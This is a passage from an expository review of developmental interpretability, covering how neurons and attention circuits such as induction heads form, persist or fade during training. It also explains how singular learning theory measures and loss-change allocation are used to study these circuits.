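The channels form only with training, but they don't depend on particular data. A researcher who found one in the digit network might wrongly conclude that it helps to recognise digits. Training the same architecture on house prices would expose the mistake, because channels form there too. The channels may still be useful in some general way, since poorly trained networks lacked them, but some networks were accurate even though their starting weights prevented channels from forming. The experiments used small, fully connected networks, so they don't show that transformers develop the same pattern.

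### Class-selective neurons

In networks that classify images, some neurons respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and weakly to everything else. Many researchers took these neurons as a clue to how a network recognises cats. A common measure is the class selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on other images scores 0.8.

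Leavitt and Morcos review conflicting ablation results on whether selective neurons are useful. Morcos and others reported in 2018 that networks with more selective neurons did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse. Zhou and colleagues found that removing selective neurons lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always the class a neuron responded to. Gains on other classes often kept overall accuracy steady. When Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively, selectivity appeared useful.

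Leavitt and Morcos changed the training loss instead, adding a term that penalised selectivity. This raised the test accuracy of an 18-layer network on the Tiny ImageNet dataset by over 2%. In a 20-layer network trained on another dataset, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and nearly to zero with an accuracy drop of only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried. In the 2025 Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra uses selective neurons as an example of a property that looks essential but may be limiting the model's performance.

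However, Leavitt and Morcos measured accuracy on new images, while gradient descent lowers the loss on training images. A property can lower that loss and still reduce accuracy on new images. Their result shows that networks can do without much of their selectivity, but it doesn't explain why they develop it.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, took up that question with a 50-layer network and the much larger ImageNet dataset. They measured selectivity after every epoch (one pass through the training images). In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few. Ablating the most selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later, but ablating random neurons did even more damage throughout.

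Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty on selectivity at different times. Applying it from the beginning left both training and validation accuracy well below normal. Starting it at any point from the end of the first epoch up to the fifth made little difference. They conclude that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a finished network are left over from a brief period when they helped. They suggest that the network is close to linear at first, so later layers can use class information from early layers as a crude shortcut.

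This is good evidence against a continuing benefit, and weaker evidence for the original benefit. A mild penalty from the beginning did little harm, which fits the earlier results of Leavitt and Morcos. Strongly increasing selectivity during the first four epochs also hurt, so any large interference during the first epoch may be harmful. It is still unknown how early selectivity helps, if it does, and the experiments covered only one family of networks and one dataset.

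### Interpretability creationism

A researcher with only the finished 50-layer network would have found selective neurons but no good reason for them. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Saphra calls it "creationist" to explain a network's final state without considering how it developed. Saphra argues that a structure may be a leftover from early training, a precondition for something that formed later, or a side effect, and that these can look alike in the finished network.

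She accepts that some questions can be answered without the training history. For example, examining the final network is enough to show that a neuron activates in the presence of some property. She also concedes that causal claims need interventions, not just observations of training.

One of her projects shows what checkpoints can add. Her co-authors had finetuned text classifiers many times and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that behaved differently on new inputs. One cluster might have contained models that had not finished learning. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, so they were stuck, although some other models moved to a better cluster.

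In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to AI research in general. An account of the training process can apply to any model the process produces, not only to the one whose weights were studied.

### How a checkpoint study works

Developmental interpretability is the study of how mechanisms form during training. Kendiukhov (2025) likens it to embryology in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*. A typical study begins with a score for the circuit. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) scores heads for induction using 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each containing a pair AB and ending in a second A. The score is the head's attention to B divided by its average attention to unrelated positions. Xu counts a head as an induction head if this ratio is at least 50.

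The next step is to compute the score at every available checkpoint. The table shows these scores for the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B, a model with a billion parameters. It also shows the participation ratio, which measures roughly how many independent directions the head's output varies in.

| Training tokens (billions) | Induction score | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
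| 0.13 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.54 | 0.2 | 27.4 |
| 1.07 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| 6.3 | 171.8 | 48.1 |
| 21 | 150.7 | 35.6 |
| 300 | 181.6 | 28.3 |

The researcher then dates the circuit's formation to between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens, when this head crossed the threshold. Only more closely spaced checkpoints could narrow that range. The participation ratio had already jumped by the time training reached 0.54 billion tokens, so the head was changing well before it had a recognisable induction pattern.

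The last step is to compare that date with changes in loss and behaviour, such as the jump in in-context learning when induction heads formed. Kendiukhov puts in-context learning at less than 0.15 nats before that jump and about 0.4 after (a nat is the unit of a loss based on the natural logarithm). The total loss can hide such changes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the overall curve was smooth, and researchers could see abrupt improvements on particular types of example only when they split up the loss.

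The choice of score can make a component's date earlier or later. In the study of head groups, Xu found that ablating heads that attend mainly to the first token of a text did damage about 2 billion tokens before those heads had that attention pattern. At one checkpoint, heads that attend to the previous token had a sharp pattern, but ablating them had no detectable effect. Attention patterns are easier to measure, but the date when a component begins to affect predictions is more relevant to a claim about benefit.

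### Induction heads that come and go

Xu applied the induction score to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many parallel sub-networks. About two thirds of the heads in each final induction circuit had crossed the threshold within the first 0.3% to 2% of training.

After the circuit first appeared, some of its heads dropped out and others joined. Xu measured the overlap between the first and final circuits by dividing the number of heads in both by the number in either. The overlap was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. In OLMo, it was low entirely because new heads joined later. In OLMoE, the scores of the two strongest early heads fell from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1.

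Ablation showed that when a head's score fades, the head may or may not still contribute to the copying task. Three early induction heads in Pythia became attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text. Removing all three lowered copying accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed, but had no effect by the end of training. OLMoE's two strongest early heads became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the previous occurrence of the current token. When Xu ablated just one of these in the final model, accuracy still fell by 3.1 points, a large drop given that the model scored only about 4% to 5% on this artificial task.

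In Xu's view, finding the earlier occurrence is a step in induction, so the head moved to a different step of the circuit and is still part of it. The ablation suggests that the head still matters for copying but does not show how. Each model was also trained only once, and Xu expects different heads to fade or join in other runs.

Features give a more stable picture. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracked them across 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models using a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of all the checkpoints with one shared list of features. On a given piece of text, a feature has the same strength at every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own vector for turning that strength back into activations. A penalty shrinks the vector towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent, so the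 vector's length shows when the feature appears and fades.

Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually decayed. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and persisted through more than 60% of the checkpoints. Because 20 of the 32 checkpoints came before step 10,000, a feature that formed at step 1,000 could appear in at most 21 of them, or 66%, so most of these features lasted nearly to the end. In the larger model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. Xu found induction heads in Pythia 1B by step 3,000. These results don't conflict, because the models differ in size, but the formation date for "induction" depends on whether the researcher counts heads or features.

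### When a useful ability disappears

A circuit that helps lower the loss can disappear while the loss is still falling. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found an example in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one image to label. The context always included the right character with its label, and each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could copy the label from the context or memorise it in its weights.

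To find out which it was doing, they tested the network on sequences in which they had randomly relabelled the characters as 0 or 1, so it could get the right label only from the context. Accuracy rose and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after half a million steps, too soon to see the decline. The network lost the ability even though copying from context was enough to solve every training example. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline.

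A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), identified what had replaced the ability in a two-layer transformer. The network had learned to use its memory of each character's label to pick that label out from those in the context. During the change, the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, while the induction heads in the second layer stayed much the same. Putting the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints hardly changed the network's behaviour, except at the very start of training. Fixing the first layer at a given checkpoint stopped any further change in behaviour.

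The same second-layer heads had thus served two strategies in turn. The researchers also found that in-context learning could not emerge quickly without the other strategy, which was slowly forming and helped build the second layer that both strategies shared. Someone who checked when the second-layer heads formed, and saw in-context learning appear at the same time, would probably have attributed them to in-context learning alone. Both papers used artificial data, and neither shows that large language models lose in-context learning in this way.

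### What makes it the same circuit?

Subject-verb agreement is an example from real language models. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model must predict "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked this ability through one training run of Pythia 1B and ten runs of a 410-million-parameter version. Pythia 1B got 99.0% of the test pairs right at step 2,000, under 2% of the way through training, and 94.8% at the end.

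The circuit kept changing while this behaviour stayed fairly steady. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked neurons at the subject by how much they supported the correct verb, and took the smallest set that accounted for at least half the effect in two tests. One test replaced the neurons' activity with its average, and the other swapped in activity from the matching sentence with a singular or plural subject. The set for Pythia 1B had about 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. All 21 had been in the earlier set, and 18 were still in the final one. But the heads that carry the information to the verb changed. Two heads carried most of it early on, and a different one did later. Some of the same neurons then sent their output to the new head.

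Whether this circuit persisted depends on what counts as the same circuit. If a circuit is a particular set of components, this one persisted only partly, because many of its neurons stayed but its main heads did not. If it is a procedure (note the subject's number, carry it forward, choose the verb), it persisted unchanged. An earlier study by Tigges and colleagues also found that the algorithm stays stable in Pythia models while its components change. In the two-layer transformer, by contrast, the second-layer components stayed and the procedure changed. A crosscoder counts a feature as the same if it responds to the same text, even if its direction changes. Ge and colleagues found that feature directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles.

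The loss has to shape each head that joins an induction circuit late, because the head is not a copy of those already there, unlike a new skin cell, which descends from older ones. In Pythia 1B, one head in the final circuit was not an induction head when the first ones formed, yet its score eventually reached 113. This head needs a separate explanation from the first heads, because it became an induction head when others were already copying. Perhaps it handled cases that they missed.

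Claims about persistence therefore have to specify whether they are about the whole model or a particular component. Pythia 1B may have kept the ability to do induction even if a particular head has not been kept for induction. Showing that a head has been kept for induction requires evidence of a continuing effect, so the ablation has to be repeated at many checkpoints. Even then, ablation tests the effect of removing the head completely, while gradient descent responds to small changes in the weights. The local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a solution, is more closely related to those small changes.

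### What timing can rule out

Saved checkpoints help rule out explanations, because a later event cannot explain an earlier one. If a circuit that expresses doubt already works in the last pretraining checkpoint, then rewards for admitting error during reinforcement learning cannot have built it, though they may have kept it or given it a new role. The simplest way to use this reasoning is to compare the network before and after each training stage.

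Timing can also distinguish between a component's effects. If the heads that both copy random tokens and help with translation were already copying after 5 billion training tokens but had no effect on translation until 50 billion, helping with translation could not explain why they formed. If both effects appeared together, timing could not show which one explained the heads' formation, and we still would not know whether the specificity condition was met.

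Xu's study contains a real example of ruling out a cause by its timing. OLMo had an induction circuit by 23 billion tokens, but it took until 264 billion for half its heads to become attention sinks. For OLMoE, the figures were 20 and 419 billion. Widespread attention sinks therefore cannot have caused induction heads to form in either model, though some accounts treat the two as parts of the same early change in training. In Pythia, the first sinks and the induction heads appeared between the same two checkpoints, so their order is unknown.

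Eliminations of this kind are only as reliable as the score. The Pythia head in the table had an induction score of 3.9 at 1.07 billion tokens, far below the threshold, but a weak tendency to copy may already have lowered the loss a little. If so, the benefit came before the official formation date, and an event between the two could be mistaken for a cause.

A match in timing proves much less than a mismatch. Most of the features that Ge and colleagues tracked began to form around step 1,000, so a structure that appears then will coincide with many of them. One change can also follow another because both depend on a third.

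Saphra describes language models that fill in missing words, some of which develop attention heads that follow grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Across 25 finished models, the strength of this pattern did not correlate significantly with the loss or with scores on a grammar test. During training, however, the pattern appeared abruptly at about step 20,000, together with a steep drop in loss, and grammar scores jumped soon afterwards. This order of events was suggestive but could not show whether the heads had caused the improvement, so Saphra and her colleagues retrained the model with the pattern suppressed or encouraged.

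### Which training records are public

Pythia remains unusually well suited to this work because it has many checkpoints and researchers can reconstruct its training batches. The PolyPythias collection, which Yao and colleagues used, adds nine training runs of the 410-million-parameter model with different random seeds. Several runs let a researcher check whether a sequence of events recurs or happened once by chance.

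The OLMo family also has public checkpoints and training data, but the checkpoints for the models in Xu's study start late. The earliest public checkpoint comes after 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and after 20 billion for OLMoE. OLMoE already had induction heads by then, so its public checkpoints don't show them forming. The full Olmo 3 release is more useful for questions about later training.

Companies with closed models rarely share any of this. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies seldom include intermediate checkpoints even when they give researchers some access to a model's internals, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. For a circuit shaped by reinforcement learning, an outsider would also need the replies the model wrote during training and the scores they received. Someone who can only send prompts to a closed model cannot ablate a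 circuit or determine when it formed during training.

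## Measuring how the loss constrains a circuit during training

Researchers in one branch of developmental interpretability test small changes to the weights, like those gradient descent makes, instead of removing whole components. At each checkpoint, they make many small random changes to the weights and record how much the loss rises. If almost any small change to a component raises the loss, the loss constrains that component tightly.

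The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. For example, if a signal is multiplied by two weights in turn, doubling the first and halving the second does not change the output.

### Counting the near-optimal weights

Suppose a network has only two weights, x and y. If each weight has to be zero separately, the loss might be x² + y². If the weights act one after the other and only their product has to be zero, the loss is x²y². The loss x² + y² is zero only when both weights are zero, while x²y² is zero whenever at least one of them is.

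The local learning coefficient turns this difference into a number. Choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient λ by how fast this volume shrinks as ε approaches zero:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, and m is a whole number, the multiplicity, which makes a smaller correction to the rate.

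For x² + y², the settings within the tolerance fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. For x²y², they fill a cross along both axes. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, the area of the cross is 2√ε log(1/ε) + 4√ε. The first term dominates when ε is small, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross about 0.22, roughly 700 times as much. A lower coefficient means the loss constrains the weights less.

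The coefficient does not measure steepness. If the loss is 100x² + y², the disc becomes an ellipse with a tenth of the area, but that area still shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ is still 1. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the coefficient to a count of effective parameters. In simple cases, a direction adds 1/2 to the coefficient if the loss rises with the square of the distance, 1/4 if it rises with the fourth power, and nothing if the loss stays flat.

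Nobody can compute such a volume directly for millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. Starting from the trained weights w*, a program takes gradient steps with random noise added and a pull back towards w*. It therefore wanders among nearby settings and spends most of its time where the loss is low. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ [average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)]

where L_n is the loss on n examples, the average runs over the sampled settings w, and β sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. If there are many good settings nearby, the sampler finds them and the average stays low. For x² + y² with a negligible pull, the average loss is 1/(nβ), so the estimate is 1, as it should be.

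### Fit against complexity

Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner doesn't settle on one weight setting. It spreads probability over all of them and shifts it towards the settings that best predict the data. The probability that goes to the neighbourhood of a solution w* depends on its free energy, which for large n is approximately

F_n ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n

The neighbourhood with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability. The first term penalises poor fit, and the second penalises complexity, as measured by the coefficient. Because n grows much faster than log n, fit matters more relative to complexity as data accumulate.

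Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 2.10 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 2.00 and a coefficient of 30. After 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 2,169 and 2,207, so learning favors the simple solution. After 2,000 examples, they are about 4,276 and 4,228, so learning favors the complex one. The switch happens at roughly 1,460 examples. The formula therefore predicts that learning will tend to proceed in stages, with sudden moves to solutions that fit better and have higher coefficients.

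Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. The network represents inputs as directions in a plane. In one solution, five directions form a regular pentagon and the network leaves out the sixth input. In another, all six form a hexagon, which lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.048 and raises the coefficient from 7 to 8.5. The formula predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and Chen and colleagues observed it between 600 and 700 when they sampled from the Bayesian distribution.

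They also trained the network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches. The loss fell in steps, and the estimated coefficient rose at each drop.

Hoogland and colleagues looked for stages in the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated the model's coefficient throughout training and used the plateaus in the curve to divide training into five stages. In the first, up to step 900, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By the end of the second, at step 6,500, it had learned common phrases of three or four tokens. Heads that attend to the previous token developed mainly in the third stage, up to step 8,500, and induction heads in the fourth, up to step 17,000. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth.

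The plateaus thus marked recognisable changes, although the method was not designed to look for those changes in particular. The heads that later formed the induction circuit had already begun to read from and write to shared directions during the second stage, before this showed in their attention patterns. But the coefficient fell during the third stage, whereas the standard account of stages predicts a rise. A fall at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem. They also leave establishing a causal link between changes in the coefficient and changes in the model to future work.

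### Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning

A training run has one weight setting at a time and changes it step by step, so it can't compare the free energies of distant solutions and may be unable to reach a better one. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) states that there is little reason in advance to expect methods such as SGD to prefer the solutions that Bayesian learning prefers. Chen and colleagues concede that there is "no *necessary* relation" between Bayesian transitions and transitions during SGD training. Their own network is an example, since they never saw SGD switch from pentagon to hexagon.

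The main reply is that the geometry of the loss determines both where SGD goes and where Bayesian probability concentrates, as Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues argue in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023). Chen and colleagues propose more specifically that each transition in training should have an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, though not every Bayesian transition need occur in training. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes treating the neighbourhood of each point along the training path as a separate small Bayesian model, so that the theory can be applied without assuming that SGD searches all possible weights.

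A second reply is that SGD itself approximates Bayesian sampling. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), this holds when the steps and batches are small and the gradient noise changes slowly from one weight setting to the next. Hennick and De Baerdemacker, in *Almost Bayesian*, reach a similar result for long runs. If SGD settles into a steady state around a solution, the distribution of its weights is close to a Bayesian one, adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each setting. These results are weakest while a circuit is forming, which is when a history of circuits most needs them, because the network has not yet settled.

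Experiments also provide evidence for the correspondence. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, it ended up with a lower coefficient, so ordinary training settings affect this kind of complexity. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the Bayesian theory to choose which training text to reweight, and so made an induction circuit form earlier or later under ordinary training. They still call the correspondence a hypothesis, which seems right.

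The objection mainly weakens the free-energy formula as an explanation of why a network went through certain stages. It is less of a problem for the coefficient as a measurement, because the volume V(ε) depends only on the weights and the loss, not on how training reached those weights.

### One component and one kind of data

A coefficient for the whole network can't show which circuit the loss constrains. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore restrict it in two ways in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They hold every weight outside one component fixed, so the sampler moves only that component's weights and the volume covers only those weights. They can also compute the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code, instead of the training data. The rest of the estimator stays the same.

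Wang and colleagues applied this to the kind of two-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied, with eight heads in each layer. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first, but the curves later separated. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the head types that the researchers had identified independently from attention patterns and ablations. Some heads attended to the previous or current token, some did induction, and the rest were "multigram" heads, which help to predict common token sequences, including sequences with gaps. In the second layer, coefficients were higher for heads that had memorised more sequences and lower for heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or closing a bracket.

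A head with a low coefficient can therefore still be important. Induction takes little information to specify, but it accounts for much of the model's in-context learning.

Changing the data showed which text each head was most involved with. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher coefficients on code than on the general training text, and heads specialising in sequences that are rare in code to have lower ones. The results matched both expectations. The model's two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. They then ablated each head in turn to see which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

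The method also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that nobody had described. They trained a one-layer transformer and used its output as the data for the measurement, so the text contained only patterns that a single layer can produce. From about the third stage of training, this simple text constrained the first layer's multigram heads markedly less than the full training data did. Wang and colleagues inferred that these heads were shifting from simple sequences to supporting heads in the second layer.

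Wang and colleagues tested the idea another way. One first-layer head mattered for closing brackets at the end of training but had served a different set of sequences at step 8,500. A second-layer head also specialised in closing brackets. They replaced the first-layer multigram heads' output with its average, but only where it entered this second-layer head. This made the model worse at closing nested brackets, and the effect appeared when they expected the heads to change roles. The replacement had little effect on unnested brackets by the end of training.

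This looks like co-option within a single training stage. The first-layer heads formed while they were predicting simple sequences, and later began supplying input to other heads. An ablation of the finished model would have shown only the later role. The coefficients suggested where to look for the change, and the ablations and patching established what the heads were doing.

### Susceptibility

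Refining the coefficient by data requires a separate round of sampling for each kind of text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced a measure that works for single tokens. The per-token susceptibility of a component C, for a token y that follows the context x, is

χ = −Cov(φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w))

The covariance is over weight settings sampled near the trained ones. L(w) is the average loss over the training data, and ℓ_xy(w) is the loss on the single token y. φ_C(w) is the rise in the average loss when only the component's weights change.

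Suppose a program nudges an induction head's weights in thousands of small ways, and some of the nudges worsen predictions in general. If those same nudges make "Dursley" much less likely at a place where the text repeats it, the overall loss and the loss on that token rise together, and the susceptibility is strongly negative. If they make "Dursley" more likely, it is strongly positive. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average over all tokens, then interpret a large negative value as the head helping to produce the token and a large positive value as the head suppressing it. A value near zero means that the nudges that matter to the head's overall performance have little systematic effect on this token.

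Up to a scaling factor, the same number is also the rate at which the average of φ_C would change if the training data contained slightly more of that token in that context. The sign is negative because more text that relies on the head would keep the sampled weights closer to their present values, which would lower the average. Kreer and colleagues' Bayesian influence functions use similar sampling to estimate the effect of individual training examples.

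In the two-layer model, Baker and colleagues could separate the induction circuit from the other heads by their susceptibilities alone. The signal was small, since a single pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, leaving only the remainder to distinguish the heads. The susceptibilities also had very little correlation with the change in each token's loss after ablation, so the two measurements evidently carry different information and neither can replace the other.

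### A test on Pythia 1B

These studies used models of about 3 million parameters. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun tested whether such measurements agree with the results of interventions in Pythia 1B. They first used ablation and patching, without any geometry, to find a circuit for closing nested brackets. It included 26 of the model's 144 components (its attention heads and the block of neurons in each layer). When they removed the part of the activations that encodes which brackets are open, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left it at around 60%.

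Ji and colleagues then measured how tightly each component's weights were constrained at all 154 checkpoints. The usual sampler was unsuitable because it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to prevent this left the sampler with almost no information about the loss. They therefore restricted their measurements to weight changes small enough to preserve the predictions. Within that range, the loss was almost exactly a parabola in every direction, so the Fisher information, an older measure of curvature, accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and the higher-order effects that distinguish singular learning theory added very little.

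Changes in a component's total curvature between consecutive checkpoints tended to accompany changes in the effect of ablating it, with a median correlation of 0.51 after controlling for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. But when Ji and colleagues paired each component's curvature with the typical ablation effect across the model, the correlation was still 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore reflected a trend that all the components shared.

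The number of constrained directions was more specific to each component, with a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and 0.13 with the typical ablation effect. But it hardly tracked the growth of the bracket circuit, with a correlation of only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't increase the count.

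They also examined pairs of components. Ablating two components together can do more or less damage than expected from ablating each separately, and the curvature includes a term for this interaction. For 43 pairs from the circuit, the correlation over training between that term and the extra effect of joint ablation was 0.14 to 0.16 on three independent batches of brackets, compared with 0.05 for 43 matched control pairs. The difference is consistent but small, and 28 of the circuit pairs came from the eight heads of the first layer.

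At the final checkpoint, the estimated coefficients ranked components similarly to ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit. They studied one model and one artificial task. At this scale, a researcher can't yet use the coefficients to pick out a circuit and expect interventions to confirm it.

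### From constraint to selection

These measurements suit persistence best of the four conditions, because they help distinguish a circuit that the loss still holds in place from one that survives unused. If a head's coefficient on code stays well above zero until the end of training, the loss on code is not flat around that head, and updates on code will tend to correct its weights if they drift.

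The evidence about benefit is weaker. Near a minimum, a high coefficient shows that slightly changing the component's weights makes the network do worse, but the network might do no better with the component than without it. For example, slightly changing the weights of Saphra's obsolete grammar head would disrupt the later components' corrections and raise the loss, so the head would seem tightly constrained even though it no longer helps. The Pythia measurements are even less direct evidence of benefit, because Ji and colleagues measured changes in the model's own predictions, whether or not those predictions were correct.

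Causation is the one condition the method does not establish. Wang and colleagues suggest that code "may have" shaped the induction head that specialised in it. But the head could have formed on repeated phrases in ordinary prose, and code could have begun to constrain it later. If checkpoints showed that the head was already copying before its coefficient on code rose, that would be evidence against code as the original cause.

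A component can become more constrained without changing. Ji and colleagues attributed each change in a component's curvature to the weights responsible. The component's own weights accounted for about a fifth, earlier parts of the network for about a third, and later parts for the rest. A rising coefficient may therefore mean that the rest of the network has come to depend more on a head, not that training changed the head itself.

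Refining by data makes the measurement more specific about the kind of text, but not about the effect within it. Code has repeated names, matched brackets and unusual punctuation, and a high coefficient on code doesn't show which of these matters. More carefully chosen text can separate them, as the one-layer model's output did for simple sequences.

Ablation can't distinguish the two doubt-expressing networks with identical weights, but these measurements could, because they depend on the loss as well as the weights. If both networks answer a drug question correctly and without expressing doubt, nudging the circuit to express doubt would raise the error-trained network's loss and lower the topic-trained network's. But a researcher would have to know which loss each network was trained on, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

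## Tracing a circuit to particular examples and losses

If the loss on computer code tightly constrains a copying head, training on code may have formed the head or may only be maintaining it. To find out which, a researcher has to trace how particular examples changed the head's weights as it formed. One approach divides each change in loss among the weights that changed and the examples whose loss fell. Another estimates how the circuit would have differed if an example had been given slightly more weight in training. The two approaches can give different answers because an example can help form a circuit without affecting the final circuit.

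### Dividing up each change in loss

When a training step moves the weights, the loss changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ g₁Δθ₁ + g₂Δθ₂ + …

Here g₁ is the gradient for the first weight and Δθ₁ is how far that weight moved, so each product is one weight's part of the change. Janice Lan and colleagues introduced this calculation in 2019 as loss change allocation. A training loss is a sum over examples, so the same calculation works for a single example or a single term of the loss.

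Suppose a copying circuit has only two weights. The training loss is the loss on repeated text plus the loss on translations, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| | First weight | Second weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the repetition loss | −0.4 | 0 | |
| Gradient of the translation loss | −0.1 | 0.2 | |
| Movement of the weight | +0.05 | −0.02 | |
| Change in the repetition loss | −0.020 | 0 | −0.020 |
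| Change in the translation loss | −0.005 | −0.004 | −0.009 |

Each weight moves by −0.1 times the sum of its two gradients. The step lowers both losses, so it benefits the network on both kinds of text. But the repetition loss caused 0.04 of the first weight's 0.05 movement. Training on repeated text alone would still have lowered the translation loss by 0.004, nearly half of its actual fall. A weight change can therefore lower a loss whose gradient contributed little to that change. To address the causation condition, a researcher also has to split each weight's movement by the loss term that produced it.

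That split is easy for plain gradient descent. With Adam, momentum carries part of each batch's gradient into later steps, so some of a weight's movement at each step comes from earlier batches. The approximation is also accurate only for small movements, so checkpoints have to be close together.

A single weight rarely corresponds to a recognisable skill. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore divide the loss among directions in weight space, each of which combines many weights. They call the method POLCA, for projection-oriented loss change allocation. For a direction b and a training example x, the main term is

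⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩ × ⟨b, θ_new − θ_old⟩

When a network moves along a direction b, an example's loss changes by roughly the slope of that loss along b times how far the network moved along b, plus a smaller correction for curvature. At successive checkpoints, Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, each at right angles to those already chosen. They drop any direction along which the average loss rose over training, because it probably reflects oscillation. For each remaining direction, they keep a running total of each token's loss changes and group tokens whose totals follow similarly shaped curves.

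Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that required carrying a 1. At best, 51% of the tokens in a group involved a carry. The original weight-by-weight method produced a group with 79%, and POLCA produced one with 97%. The ordinary loss had levelled off by step 1,000, but about a third of POLCA's groups improved most sharply after that. The researchers call these improvements hidden breakthroughs, because gains on some tokens along one direction disappear in the average.

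In a small model trained on English Wikipedia, one group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, the same change to the weights had opposite effects on the loss for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Induction heads similarly made "Dursleys" easier to predict and "Mrs Potter" harder.

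POLCA gives evidence about which tokens benefited from parameter movement as a skill formed, which ablating the finished network cannot provide. It does not show which tokens caused that movement. The directions run through the whole network, so someone still has to find the components they alter. Kangaslahti and colleagues used models of 9 and 40 million parameters, and they expect the curvature calculations and frequent checkpoints to be obstacles in larger ones.

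### Influence functions

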